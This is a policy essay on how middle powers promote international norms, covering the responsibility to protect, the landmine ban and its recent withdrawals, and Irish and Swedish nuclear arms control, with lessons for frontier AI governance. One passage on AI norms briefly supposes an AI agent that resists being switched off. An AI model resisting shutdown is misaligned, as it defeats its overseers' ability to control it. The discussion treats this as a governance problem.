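Speeches fit the same pattern. Johannes Scherzinger studied how speakers in the Security Council referred to R2P and found that roughly 65% of them were positive about it. Jarvis read the General Assembly's debates from 2009 to 2024 and found broad agreement on the first two pillars, while the third remained deeply contested. In the 2023 debate, Russia came close to contesting R2P's validity. It urged developing countries not to accept a link between R2P and development aid, and complained that supporters were attaching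 R2P to "subjects that are popular in the United Nations".

Most other critics ask for changes to R2P rather than reject it. Turkey argued in 2023 that the definition of R2P must rest on the broadest possible consensus and take account of the fight against terrorist organisations. Jarvis points out that Turkey had used humanitarian claims to justify its military operations in Syria. In 2024 Morocco asked for a consensus-based approach with a prevention programme. A version of R2P that satisfied both governments would be of little use against a state that attacks its own people and calls them terrorists.

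Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's distinction is therefore more useful for showing that R2P has survived than for showing what is left of it. A government that dislikes pillar three does not need to attack R2P's validity, because it can praise prevention every year and object to each proposed response.

### Promoting a norm that has become politicized

R2P had long suited niche diplomacy, in which a smaller state concentrates its limited resources on one policy area. After Libya, some governments took any mention of R2P as support for Western intervention, so its supporters had to decide whether to keep using the name. *R2P Niche Diplomacy and Norm Development in Times of Politicization* (2023) compares how Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden dealt with this between 2017 and 2022.

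The study uses speeches at the UN and in national parliaments, and anonymous interviews with diplomats, civil servants and NGO staff. Some of the interviews took place in New York in the first half of 2022. The study aimed to establish what each government meant by R2P in practice, including when it worked on atrocities without using the term. It counted as R2P language any reference to Ban's pillars or to the responsibility of states and the international community to protect.

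Denmark kept using the term "responsibility to protect" (R2P) and continually supported initiatives that used it. It had helped to start a network of national R2P officials in 2010. During the period of the study, the UN Human Rights Council adopted a resolution on R2P in 2020 and the General Assembly adopted one in 2021.

Sweden and the Netherlands prioritized accountability, making the people and governments behind atrocities answer for them. Much of this work is collecting evidence. The General Assembly set up a body to do this for Syria in 2016, and the Human Rights Council set up another for Myanmar in 2018. In September 2020 the Dutch government announced that it was holding Syria responsible for gross human rights violations. In 2023 the Netherlands and Canada took Syria to the International Court of Justice under the UN Convention against Torture.

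Both approaches have drawbacks. The study concludes that explicit R2P diplomacy strengthens the norm in the long term, because a norm lasts partly through governments repeating it. Leaving out the name may achieve more in the short term, since delegations that distrust R2P have less to object to. But each success achieved this way also narrows what people understand R2P to cover, and implies that even its supporters find the term awkward. Accountability in particular mostly comes after the killing, whereas R2P was a commitment to prevent or stop it.

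Research on an overlapping group of countries describes more of the tactics. *States' framing of mass atrocity crimes* (2024) examines UN speeches and interviews from Denmark, Sweden and Canada and identifies six:

- pointing to emerging crises to keep the subject urgent
- presenting a local problem as a global one
- condemning those responsible
- bundling R2P with other norms
- defining R2P and repeating its content
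- finding new institutions to discuss it in

The last of these partly explains the attention to the Human Rights Council, where no state has a veto. *Leadership Styles and International Agenda-Setting* (2025) covers the same three countries and finds that they led mostly by enabling others. They supported informal forums where governments and other participants could develop ideas, then took the results back to formal UN meetings. A small foreign ministry can do this work, because it requires good contacts and persistence more than military or economic power.

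Even Canada, which sponsored the original commission, has moved away from the term "responsibility to protect" (R2P). In *'Soft contestation' of the responsibility to protect* (2025), Knapp and Fritzler use interviews and official texts to trace Canadian and Swedish policy since 2000. They find that both governments still acknowledge their early role rhetorically but have retreated from leadership. Both substitute other terms for parts of R2P, which avoids its political baggage and makes action easier, but also softly contests the norm from within. A hostile government would have trouble doing the same damage, because its change of wording would not suggest that R2P's supporters had moved on.

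Some of the difference between Denmark and the other two countries may come from where their diplomats were working, and less from what their governments believed. Sweden sat on the Security Council in 2017 and 2018 and the Netherlands in 2018, and any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution there. The two countries helped to draft a resolution condemning the starvation of civilians as a method of warfare, which the Council adopted unanimously in May 2018. Denmark had no seat in those years, so it could insist on a contested phrase without risking a veto. The 2023 study suggests Denmark's candidacy for a Council seat in 2025–26 as a case for later research, which would help to separate the two explanations.

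### Friends, focal points and new champions

Supporters also built two networks that do not depend on any one government's support. One is the Group of Friends of the Responsibility to Protect, which includes 55 states and the European Union and issues joint statements at the UN. Its active members have included Australia, Botswana, Canada, Costa Rica, Croatia, Ghana and Rwanda. The 55 states are under a third of UN members and about half the number that voted for the 2021 resolution, which gives a rough idea of how many governments will work for R2P as well as vote for it.

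The second network consists of focal points, senior officials whom governments appoint to follow R2P at home. More than sixty states have appointed one since 2010, as have the European Union and the Organization of American States. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, an advocacy organisation in New York, acts as secretariat for both networks. A focal point gives diplomats someone to call in another capital and may keep the subject alive when a minister leaves. Brazil's initiative would have benefited from that continuity. But the number of appointments is weak evidence of influence, because a focal point may have the minister's attention or may hold the role in name only.

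Some of the newer champions of R2P are neither Western nor especially liberal. *Locating Norm Entrepreneurship* (Stefan, 2021) argues that nationalism has made R2P harder to promote in the West, while small states with regional ambitions have become unexpected supporters. It focuses particularly on Qatar and Egypt. The Gambia, a country of under three million people, went further than either in November 2019, when it brought a case against Myanmar at the International Court of Justice over the treatment of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. The case relied on the Genocide Convention. In January 2020 the court issued a binding order, which no state could veto, requiring Myanmar to protect the Rohingya from genocidal acts while the case continued.

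Stefan thinks that such support makes R2P more legitimate because it weakens the charge that R2P is a Western project. This is plausible for The Gambia, which took a risk for people on another continent. It is harder to judge for Qatar, which had armed the Libyan rebels in 2011, and for Egypt, which Stefan credits with leadership on prevention but which voted against the General Assembly's 2021 resolution. Egypt's position is consistent if prevention means helping governments stay stable, but that is a different purpose from protecting people against their governments.

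### Robust, hollow or decaying

People have been declaring R2P dead for most of its existence. Evans himself asked in 2008 whether its time had come and gone, and in November 2011 the *New York Times* published an opinion piece by the American writer David Rieff titled "R2P, RIP". Academics accept that governments still support R2P but disagree about whether that support still matters much.

Jennifer Welsh, a political scientist who served as the UN's special adviser on R2P, is more hopeful in *Norm Robustness and the Responsibility to Protect* (2019). She concludes that R2P's validity remains intact and that its end is hard to foresee. Votes and speeches since then mostly support her, because few governments reject the principle even when they could easily do so. But Welsh also thinks the unending dispute over how to apply R2P is beginning to affect its validity. She warns against counting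 food deliveries as R2P in action, since R2P was meant to protect people from systematic killing.

Aidan Hehir accepts the evidence of consensus on R2P, but in *Hollow Norms and the Responsibility to Protect* (2019) he argues that it means little. If R2P requires almost nothing of governments, nearly all of them can endorse it, and their endorsements don't show that the norm is strong. Hehir's best evidence is the record since 2011. Governments continued to praise R2P at the UN while mass atrocities took place in Syria, Myanmar, Ethiopia, Sudan and Gaza. In 2024 he asked why R2P had spread so widely without significantly changing what states do, when theories of norms predict that it would.

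Hehir's argument unavoidably undercounts successful prevention. There is little to record when a warning or a mediator prevents a massacre, so a list of atrocities will always make prevention look less effective than it is. In 2013, Kenneth Roth, then the director of Human Rights Watch, saw "renewed vitality" in R2P because of international efforts to prevent genocide in the Central African Republic. Still, R2P's supporters claimed that it would change how states respond to the worst cases, and that change is hard to find in the worst cases since Libya.

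Jarvis argues that the search for agreement itself contributed to R2P's problems. Supporters responded to Libya by emphasising the parts of R2P that nobody opposed. Those parts were vague, so other governments could attach R2P to policies they already favoured without breaking or denouncing the norm. In 2009 the Philippines worried that R2P would draw attention away from development, but by 2023 South Africa was describing the two as clearly aligned. Speakers referred to prevention 78 times in the 2009 debate and 197 times in 2023.

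Jarvis's clearest example is China, which has promoted development as the way to prevent atrocities, as long as the government concerned consents. After Myanmar's army drove out hundreds of thousands of Rohingya, China presented its support for economic development in Rakhine State, where they had lived, as a contribution to prevention. Jarvis cites earlier work by Gallagher that casts doubt on this reasoning. Most atrocities do happen in countries with low or medium levels of development, but the vast majority of the least developed countries have had no mass atrocity this century. General development aid is therefore poorly targeted as a way to prevent atrocities.

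The word counts are the weaker part of Jarvis's evidence. The secretary-general's report for the 2023 debate dealt entirely with development and fragile states, so speakers were bound to mention prevention often. The commission had also strongly emphasized prevention in 2001, so some of what Jarvis calls co-option could be a return to the original idea. It is also unclear whether a more confrontational campaign would have achieved more. Russia and China could still have vetoed action on Syria, as they did when R2P's supporters were most assertive.

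Jarvis is more persuasive about the drawbacks of staying quiet. Indonesia dealt with Myanmar through private diplomacy instead of public criticism or sanctions, and some scholars praised this as a form of R2P that respected sovereignty. Alex Bellamy, a long-standing supporter of R2P, replied that quiet diplomacy has "an unblemished track record of failure" in preventing atrocities. R2P supporters without much military or economic power also have few other ways to apply pressure if they give up public criticism for the sake of consensus.

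Gallagher thinks "Is R2P dead?" is too easy a question for its defenders, because they can always point to another debate or resolution. In his view, the norm is alive but in grave crisis. Its champions are not powerful, and the last four special advisers on R2P each served less than three years, amid complaints about a lack of support. The powerful states that once backed R2P have also damaged its credibility. For example, the United States and Britain supplied arms to Israel and Saudi Arabia that Gallagher links to atrocities in Gaza and Yemen. Gallagher also spoke to members of the unit Britain set up in 2022 to prevent mass atrocities, and found that they either knew little about R2P or deliberately avoided the term.

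## The ban on landmines

Before he launched Canada's commission on intervention, Foreign Minister Lloyd Axworthy had helped to create a norm by a quite different method. At a conference in Ottawa in October 1996, he invited other governments to return in December 1997 and sign a treaty banning antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes close, although nobody had yet negotiated a text. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did not. The Mine Ban Treaty had 162 parties in November 2026, according to *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), an announcement by the mine-clearance charity MAG.

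### Leaving the UN forum

The idea of a total ban came from charities. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) traces it to October 1992, when six organisations founded the campaign after seeing what mines did in the countries where they worked. The Red Cross called for a ban in 1994. In 1996 it published a study, endorsed by a group of military officers, which concluded that the mines' limited military value did not justify the harm to civilians. This helped the case for a ban with defence ministries, its main opponents.

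Governments first tried to restrict mines by amending a 1980 UN convention on conventional weapons (CCW). Its members decide by consensus, so any one can block a change. In May 1996 they agreed that mines must be detectable and that mines scattered from aircraft or artillery must destroy themselves after a time, but armies could still lay mines. The United States wanted to take the matter to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which also works by consensus and in 1997 could not agree even to start negotiating on mines. The consensus rule still makes agreement difficult in the CCW, whose members now discuss weapons that select and attack targets on their own. At a meeting in September, opposition by the United States and Russia raised doubts about the outcome of those talks (Le Poidevin, 2026).

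Canada instead organised separate negotiations with a group of governments that included Austria, Norway, Belgium, Mexico and South Africa. Austria wrote the draft treaty. In June 1997 Belgium hosted a conference at which 97 states signed a declaration in favour of a complete ban. Only governments that endorsed the declaration could take full part in the final negotiations in Oslo that September, while the rest could observe. Everyone with a vote in Oslo had therefore already accepted that mines should be banned, and delegates argued about how to do it. A two-thirds majority could settle disputed points, so no state had a veto. Axworthy's deadline also helped, because governments that wanted to weaken the treaty had only a few weeks to find allies.

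The United States joined the talks in August and demanded an exception for Korea, the option of delaying some obligations for nine years, and a right to withdraw during a war. It also wanted a definition of antipersonnel mines that excluded those it packs with anti-tank mines. The other delegations gave the Americans an extra day to look for a compromise and then refused. President Clinton declined to sign because the treaty would have barred American mines from the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Antipersonnel Landmine Use Policy* (2021).

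Refusing the United States an exception for Korea was risky. Granting it would have given every other government with a dangerous border a reason to ask for one, and a ban without exceptions is easier to explain and to check. But if the United States had joined, even on special terms for Korea, its transfers of mines to Ukraine in 2024 would have violated the treaty. Moving the negotiations outside the UN also drew objections that Egypt and Iran, which have never joined the treaty, still raise.

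### Conduct outside the treaty

The parties mostly kept their promises. Together, ninety-four of them have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, though Greece and Ukraine are over fifteen years late in finishing. Supporters also make the stronger claim that the treaty created a stigma against mines that restrained armies outside it. The table shows the record of the three great powers that stayed out, based mostly on the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' account from late 2025.

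| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Last known instance in 2002 | Extensive in Ukraine since 2022 | None reported in 2024–25 |
| Production | Off the campaign's list of producers since 2022 | Active, including new types | On the list, but not known to be active |
| Exports | Moratorium from 1992, broken in 2024 | Formal moratorium | Formal moratorium |
| Stockpile | 3 million | 26.5 million | Under 5 million |

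Trade is the best evidence for the claim. At least nine states outside the treaty declared formal moratoria on exports. From 1999 until the American transfers in 2024, the campaign never conclusively documented one state supplying mines to another, although Iran still advertises two types for sale. The treaty helped because each country that joined stopped buying mines. It wasn't the only cause, since the American export moratorium began in October 1992, five years before anyone signed.

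The stockpile figures are weaker evidence of progress than they look, because most of the fall comes from a revised figure for China. In 1999 the campaign estimated that states outside the treaty held about 160 million mines, and it now thinks they may hold fewer than 50 million. The campaign had once put China's stockpile at 110 million, but in 2014 China told it the number was under five million, without clearly explaining how it had counted. That revision accounts for at least 105 million of a fall of roughly 110 to 115 million. China may have got rid of some of its mines, but nobody outside the country can say how many.

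Production has fallen more clearly, though mostly among states that joined the treaty. More than fifty states once made antipersonnel mines, and as many as forty have stopped. Only four of those were outside the treaty: Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States. Twelve states remain on the campaign's list of producers, and India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appear to be actively making or developing mines.

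The last known US use of antipersonnel mines was a single case in Afghanistan in 2002, when special forces laid them while waiting for a helicopter (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Images from Iran in March 2026 suggested that US aircraft had scattered anti-tank mines, which the treaty doesn't cover, but showed no antipersonnel mines. The United States was also among the three largest donors to mine clearance and related work in 2024. But its restraint has been tested little, because it has fought few wars since 1997 in which it needed to hold ground against a large army. Russia has fought such a war in Ukraine and has laid mines across vast areas of the country. Myanmar's army has used mines every year since the campaign began reporting in 1999.

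Russia has also started to oppose the norm openly. The UN General Assembly votes each year on a resolution supporting the treaty, and from 1997 to 2022 no state voted against it. In 2024, 173 states voted in favour, 14 abstained, including the United States, and only Russia voted against it.

### Five members leave

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the treaty. They argued that military threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" in weapons. Two weeks later Finland's prime minister announced that his country would leave too. The three Baltic withdrawals took effect on 27 December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) calls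 this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

The military case for withdrawal was weaker than the ministers' statement suggests. In January 2024 Latvia's armed forces advised against it. Their commander explained that mines do little to stop mechanised infantry and that watching a minefield around the clock takes many soldiers. Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that his country did not need to leave at that time. Finland's forces had written in 2022 that they did not consider the mines a critical capability. Governments can reasonably overrule their generals, and mines might deter an invasion even if they would not stop one. Finland has since committed money to the mines, under a plan that Militarnyi's *Finland to Purchase One Million Domestic Anti-Personnel Mines for €100 Million* (2026) reported in October.

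They may have hurried because of one clause in the treaty. A party that is at war when its six months' notice runs out remains bound until the war ends. The negotiators wrote that rule to stop governments from dropping the ban when it mattered, but it also means a government that expects an invasion has to leave in peacetime. Finland's prime minister said in the same announcement that the country faced no immediate military threat.

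The five states that withdrew had shown little sign of doubt beforehand. All had regularly voted for the UN resolution and condemned Russia's use of mines in Ukraine. In October 2024, Finland joined the other Nordic countries in reaffirming its commitment to the treaty and urging all other states to join. Less than six months later, it announced that it was leaving. The five had, however, become parties late by European standards, between 2003 and 2012. Norway, a leader of the original negotiations, is the only one of the six NATO members with a land border with Russia to remain in the treaty, and it has criticised the withdrawals.

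### Ukraine and the United States

Ukraine cannot leave the treaty while it is at war, so in July 2025 it notified the UN that it was suspending it. It relied on a general rule that lets a state suspend some treaties after a fundamental change of circumstances. In 1994 Russia, Britain and the United States had promised not to use force against Ukraine, and Ukraine argued that it had joined the mine ban on that understanding. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines rejects the argument because the treaty forbids mines "under any circumstances" and has no provision for suspension. The campaign seems right on the law. Still, Ukraine has suffered more than any other member from the treaty's incomplete membership, because Russia, which invaded it, never accepted the ban. The campaign also reports increasing signs that Ukraine uses mines, and that Ukrainian workshops print casings for mines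 that drones can drop.

American policy has changed with almost every president. Barack Obama limited antipersonnel mines to Korea in 2014 and Donald Trump lifted the limit in 2020, as the Stimson Center's *Biden's Disturbing Legacy on Landmines* recounts. Joe Biden restored it in 2022, then sent mines to Ukraine in November and December 2024. According to the Daily Herald's *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon*, Pete Hegseth, Trump's defence secretary, cancelled Biden's rules on 2 December 2025 and asked for a new policy within 90 days, partly to allow the use of mines anywhere in the world. Human Rights Watch was still asking what the policy was in April 2026, in its *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran*.

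Hegseth kept one limit. Under interim guidance from the Department of War (2025), as the Defense Department now calls itself, American forces may scatter antipersonnel mines from a distance only if the mines are detectable and can destroy and deactivate themselves. Those are the CCW rules of 1996, which the United States helped negotiate and later ratified. The United States therefore still accepts the limits in the weak agreement that Canada walked away from, though it has abandoned every promise to go further.

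### How the other parties responded

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called the withdrawals gravely concerning and launched a campaign to defend humanitarian disarmament. At least 22 parties objected, as did the African states as a group and the Red Cross, and Axworthy signed a joint appeal to the five governments to reconsider. But those 22 were only about one party in eight, and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines judged the public reaction "relatively muted". Several critics, including Canada, Germany and Norway, are NATO allies of the states that left and may have been reluctant to press them. Ichikawa Tomiko, the Japanese diplomat who presided over the parties' next meeting, expressed deep regret but acknowledged the five countries' security concerns.

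The treaty has kept gaining members elsewhere, with the Marshall Islands and Tonga joining in 2025 and Lebanon after them. By November 2026, no members beyond the first five had left. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) nonetheless warns that new use, production and acquisition of mines are undermining the ban. It links them to at least 6,929 deaths and injuries from mines in 2025, the most since 2020.

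The withdrawals did not cause that rise, because the first took effect only four days before the year ended. The total also includes casualties from other unexploded ordnance. The New Indian Express' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) gives 1,602 casualties for Syria, where people were returning home after the fall of the Assad government. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025 Major Findings* (2025) recorded 1,015 there for 2024, so Syria accounts for about nine-tenths of the worldwide increase of 650.

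### Which AI norms could work among members alone

Mines harm the people who live near them, so a country that stops laying mines and clears its fields makes its own farmers safer whatever Russia does. Each new member of the ban adds to the benefit. A norm on frontier AI would work the same way only if the harm falls inside the countries that adopt it and people there can do what the norm requires.

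Incident reporting is the closest AI parallel to the landmine ban. Any government can require its hospitals, banks and power companies to report when an AI system causes serious harm, wherever the developer is based. Governments that share those reports will spot a fault sooner than one that works alone. But they would miss anything that goes wrong inside the developer's company before the system is released.

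Two of the other candidate norms would partly work. A national testing body can examine any model that is on sale or free to download, although it needs the developer's cooperation to do so before release. A health ministry can forbid hospitals to use an AI agent that staff cannot switch off, but whether the model tries to resist being switched off depends on training that only the developer controls.

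Testing before release and risk thresholds depend far more on the leading developers. A government that banned the sale of untested models could protect local customers from some ordinary faults, but not from someone abroad who uses an untested model to design a pathogen or break into a power grid. Countries that give up mines make their own people safer even if another country keeps them. But if one developer publishes a dangerous model for anyone to download, everybody is exposed, even if ten others hold back equally dangerous ones.

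That comparison is a little too stark, because restraint by the most advanced developers would provide time even if others caught up some months later. Software companies could use those months to fix the flaws that a new model can exploit. But the leaders would still have to show restraint, so middle powers need the holdouts themselves to accept norms of this kind, as the campaigners for nuclear arms control did.

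The withdrawals from the landmine ban suggest that countries may abandon a norm if keeping it puts them at a disadvantage to rivals who don't. Clearing mines did as much good for Estonian and Finnish civilians in 2025 as it had ten years earlier, but giving up a weapon that a hostile neighbour was using had become more dangerous. A duty to report AI incidents would put a country at little disadvantage, so governments would have less reason to abandon it under pressure. A rule that delays a country's own developers while foreign competitors carry on would be much harder to keep.

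## Ireland and Sweden in nuclear arms control

Unlike the landmine ban, a norm on nuclear weapons could achieve little during the Cold War unless the United States and the Soviet Union accepted it. Ireland and Sweden, both neutral, still led on parts of the problem. Between 1958 and 1961 Ireland persuaded the United Nations to call for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1976 Sweden got a group of scientists appointed in Geneva to design a system for detecting nuclear tests. The superpowers accepted Ireland's idea in about three years, but the scientists' work took almost twenty to gain similar acceptance.

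### Four Irish proposals

Frank Aiken, Ireland's foreign minister, annoyed the US government in 1957 by proposing that foreign troops withdraw from central Europe. The following year he turned to a narrower problem, the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries. Three countries had them, France was about to become the fourth, and talks on disarmament had stalled. Aiken thought it would be much easier to stop countries from getting nuclear weapons than to make those that had them give them up.

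In October 1958 Aiken proposed that countries with nuclear weapons would not supply them to others and that countries without them would not build any, at first only while nuclear testing was suspended. *The Aiken Factor* (O'Driscoll, Wilson Center, 2024) identifies NATO as the main obstacle. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, the United States wanted to reassure its European allies by sharing nuclear weapons with them. Aiken withdrew his draft after winning a vote on a single paragraph, which recognised the danger of more nuclear states. The paragraph passed by 37 votes to none, with 44 abstentions, according to his answer to a parliamentary question (Oireachtas, *Nuclear Disarmament*, 1959).

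He came back with a new text every autumn.

| Year | What the Irish text asked for | For | Against | Abstained | Who held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Recognition of the danger (one paragraph) | 37 | 0 | 44 | Western-aligned states |
| 1959 | A study of a possible agreement | 68 | 0 | 12 | Soviet bloc |
| 1960 | Voluntary restraint until there was a permanent agreement | 68 | 0 | 26 | The United States and several allies |
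| 1961 | A treaty | No vote | – | – | France, reluctantly silent |

The UN General Assembly's *Prevention of the wider dissemination of nuclear weapons* (1959) and its 1960 resolution of the same name each received 68 votes in favour, but the two blocs swapped positions. Albania and Bulgaria, for example, abstained in 1959 and voted yes in 1960, while Australia and Belgium did the reverse. Aiken had passed Finnemore and Sikkink's one-third mark at his first attempt, when 37 of 81 members supported him, but for the next three years he lacked a text that both superpowers would support at the same time.

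Aiken also had critics at home. Opposition politicians complained that a tiny country was lecturing the great powers and making enemies in Washington. In January 1961 Seán MacEntee, the deputy prime minister, objected that the plan would make inequality between states permanent. But two successive prime ministers backed Aiken, and he was still foreign minister when the treaty opened for signature in 1968. Brazil's proposal on the use of force, made after the intervention in Libya, lacked this continuity.

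### The text that both superpowers accepted

In November 1960 the US Department of State was still urging NATO governments to consider the resolution's "restrictive implications" for the alliance. John F. Kennedy became president two months later, and his administration was willing to overrule the resolution's many doubters. Durbrow, an American diplomat at NATO, reported that the alliance's secretary-general thought the commitment would affect NATO's strength even if it applied only to weapons under national control.

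The Irish delegation got round this by showing drafts to both blocs and adjusting them, according to *Irish Resolution on Preventing the Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (Ronan, 1961), a confidential report to Dublin by one of the delegates. The text called on nuclear powers to refrain from "relinquishing control" of their weapons. The United States could therefore keep bombs in West Germany, and train German soldiers to use the launchers, as long as Americans kept control of the warheads. Ukraine's foreign minister, speaking for the Soviet bloc, complained about this gap but supported the resolution. Moscow worried most about a West German bomb, which the text ruled out.

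Inspection was the other difficulty. Ireland's first draft in 1961 provided for inspection of states both with and without nuclear weapons, to check that they kept their promises. In mid-November the US Mission to the United Nations (1961) reported that the Irish were rewriting the clause to cover only states without nuclear weapons. The final version moved inspection into the preamble, in deference to the Soviet Union, so no state was required to accept it.

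France would have abstained in a vote. The Irish suggested adopting the resolution by acclamation, the French delegation reluctantly agreed, and the General Assembly passed it unanimously on 4 December 1961.

Sweden sponsored a more demanding resolution in the same session. It asked the secretary-general to find out on what conditions countries without nuclear weapons would promise neither to acquire them nor to host another country's. A promise not to host them would have threatened NATO's existing defences. Ireland declined to co-sponsor the resolution for this reason, but voted for it. The United States, Britain, France and nine other states voted against it in committee. The General Assembly adopted it by 58 votes to 10, but the eventual treaty did not ban hosting.

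### What the bargain cost

The General Assembly passed the matter to a disarmament committee in Geneva that the United States and the Soviet Union co-chaired. Ireland stayed out of the detailed talks. According to O'Driscoll, Aiken believed that the two superpowers were able to build a global agreement and shared an interest in doing so, and in 1968 he did not want other governments to delay it over details.

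The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 follows the Irish exchange closely. Nuclear powers may not hand over their weapons or control of them, and no other member may make or acquire any. The treaty recognises only the five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967 as nuclear powers. Only the other members must accept international inspection of their nuclear materials. In return, they got a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that all members would negotiate on disarmament "in good faith", with no deadline. The members made the treaty permanent in 1995, and the five still have their weapons.

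MacEntee had therefore been right about the inequality. It is less clear whether the other states made a bad bargain. Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. American security guarantees and pressure on allies probably did as much as the treaty to limit the number. A country like Ireland, which had no plans for a bomb, gave up little and gained some protection from its neighbours' nuclear ambitions. India, which wanted to keep the option of building a bomb, complained in 1961 that the Irish text didn't go far enough, and it never joined the treaty.

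Aiken's method worked because he asked the superpowers to promise something they increasingly wanted anyway. The United States and China might similarly agree to stop other countries from building frontier AI, or from getting the most advanced chips, well before they agreed to restrain their own developers. A middle power that proposed such a deal would have a good chance of success, but would be wise to settle what the two countries must do in return, and by when, before it agreed.

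### How to tell an explosion from an earthquake

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on whether these could be reliably detected, since earthquakes are frequent and can be mistaken for them. *The GSE Story* (Console 2025) recounts that experts from both blocs met in Geneva in 1958 and discussed a network of about 170 monitoring stations, which would have identified 90% of earthquakes equivalent to five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have had to visit the sites of the rest, which the Soviets estimated at 20 a year and the Americans at 100.

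Seismologists can distinguish explosions from earthquakes because the rock moves differently. An explosion pushes outward in all directions, so its waves spread almost symmetrically. In an earthquake, two masses of rock slip past each other, and the waves are stronger in some directions than in others, as *The Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* explains. The first movement from an explosion is a push at every seismic station, while the first movement from an earthquake is a push at some stations and a pull at others. An explosion also produces weak surface waves compared with the fast waves that travel through the earth's interior. Many earthquakes can also be identified by their depth, because they start far below any hole a government could drill.

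These differences are clear for large events but get lost in background noise for small ones. A government could also muffle a test by setting it off in a large cavity. Seismologists therefore began to spread many instruments over an area and add their recordings with small time delays, which strengthens a signal from one direction relative to the noise. The United States paid for such an array in Norway from 1968, because the geology there was good for recording Soviet tests. *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* (Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, 2022) is a history of the institute that ran it.

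An example from Ringdal and colleagues shows why it mattered that both sides understood the measurements. The superpowers had agreed in 1974 to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, and some Americans believed that Soviet tests in Kazakhstan were far larger. In 1988 each government let the other measure an explosion at its test site. The two explosions were of similar size, but a Norwegian array recorded the American one at magnitude 5.1 and the Soviet one at 6.9, because the rock under Nevada absorbs much more of the energy. Norwegian scientists had already found that a different type of wave gave a more reliable estimate, and by that measure the Soviet explosion was consistent with the limit. Ringdal and colleagues have all worked at NORSAR for decades and are unlikely to be neutral about its contribution, but the example supports their point because the suspected cheating was largely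 an error in converting magnitudes to yields.

### Designing a network before the negotiations

In 1973, after many expert meetings in Geneva, two young researchers at Sweden's defence research establishment, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, decided that occasional meetings would never produce anything concrete. They wanted a standing group with a mandate from governments. Sweden proposed one, and in July 1976 the Geneva disarmament conference set up the Group of Scientific Experts.

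The group had a Swedish chairman and a Norwegian secretary, and its early members included experts from the United States, the Soviet Union and both German states. Their task was to specify a monitoring system, and governments did not have to promise to negotiate a treaty that would use it. By March 1978 they had designed a system of more than fifty stations. The stations would send routine readings to international data centres over weather services' existing network and supply full recordings of interesting events on request.

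Talks between the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain on a complete test ban broke down in 1980, but the group kept meeting. East and West shared much of the work. In 1986, for example, a Canadian and an East German led the study group on stations, and a Norwegian and a Bulgarian led the one on full recordings. The group could not avoid politics entirely. Some delegations wanted to tie its work to progress on a treaty, while others replied that this was outside its technical responsibilities (Conference on Disarmament, 1986).

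The group held three large tests, mostly using natural earthquakes.

| | First test | Second test | Third test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 15 October to 14 December 1984 | 22 April to 9 June 1991 | January 1995 to early 2000 |
| Countries | 37 | 34 | 49 by August 1996, 60 by the end |
| Stations | 75 | 60 | 133 |
| Data | Basic readings, such as arrival times | Readings and recorded waveforms | Continuous waveforms from 43 main stations, more on request from 90 others |
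| Data centres | Moscow, Stockholm, Washington | The same three and Canberra | Washington only |

The first test showed that the weather network could carry the readings reliably in many parts of the world, and that most of the procedures worked. The second was more useful because it exposed more problems. According to the Conference on Disarmament (1991), about a fifth of the 65,000 detections arrived late, and more than half could not be matched to any event. Only about 40% of the events in the final lists were reported by all four data centres, though they had access to the same data. About half the stations were in or near Europe, so the network picked up European quarry blasts while its coverage of Africa and South America was thin. The group concluded that a real system should have a single data centre and tried that in the third test.

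As of 1991, the group had still not addressed how to judge whether a particular event was a nuclear explosion, although it called that question crucial for governments checking compliance. Leaving it out probably made cooperation easier, since answering it might have meant accusing a government whose scientists were taking part. Similarly, under the later test-ban treaty, international staff distribute the data and each member state judges for itself whether an event was a nuclear explosion.

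In *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons?*, Dahlman (2013) credits much of the group's success to its long mandate and stable leadership. The group had only two chairmen in twenty years, including Dahlman. Its official status also helped, because governments were more willing to fund stations and staff when they had formally joined the work. Hundreds of people outside the meetings built and ran the equipment.

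The neutral and smaller states could not have afforded all of the testing. An Australian coordinated the first test and a Canadian the second, but the United States paid for the third test's data centre, which had about fifty full-time staff and cost an estimated $30 million a year. NORSAR never had enough national funding to offer its own data centre.

### A working system without a treaty in force

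Political conditions changed quickly after the Cold War. The Soviet Union carried out its last test in October 1990, and Washington and Moscow suspended testing. In 1993 the Geneva conference agreed to negotiate a ban and decided that the negotiators should take account of the experts' work. The negotiations started in 1994 and took less than three years. The UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, with five abstentions.

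The treaty's monitoring system follows the main design from 1978, and its first seismic software came from the third test. It adds three other networks, which detect sound in the oceans, detect sound in the atmosphere, and sample the air for radioactive material. By September 2025, 307 of 321 planned facilities were operating, according to the Seismological Society of America's *Seismologists Are at the Heart of the Next 30 Years*. The system detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017.

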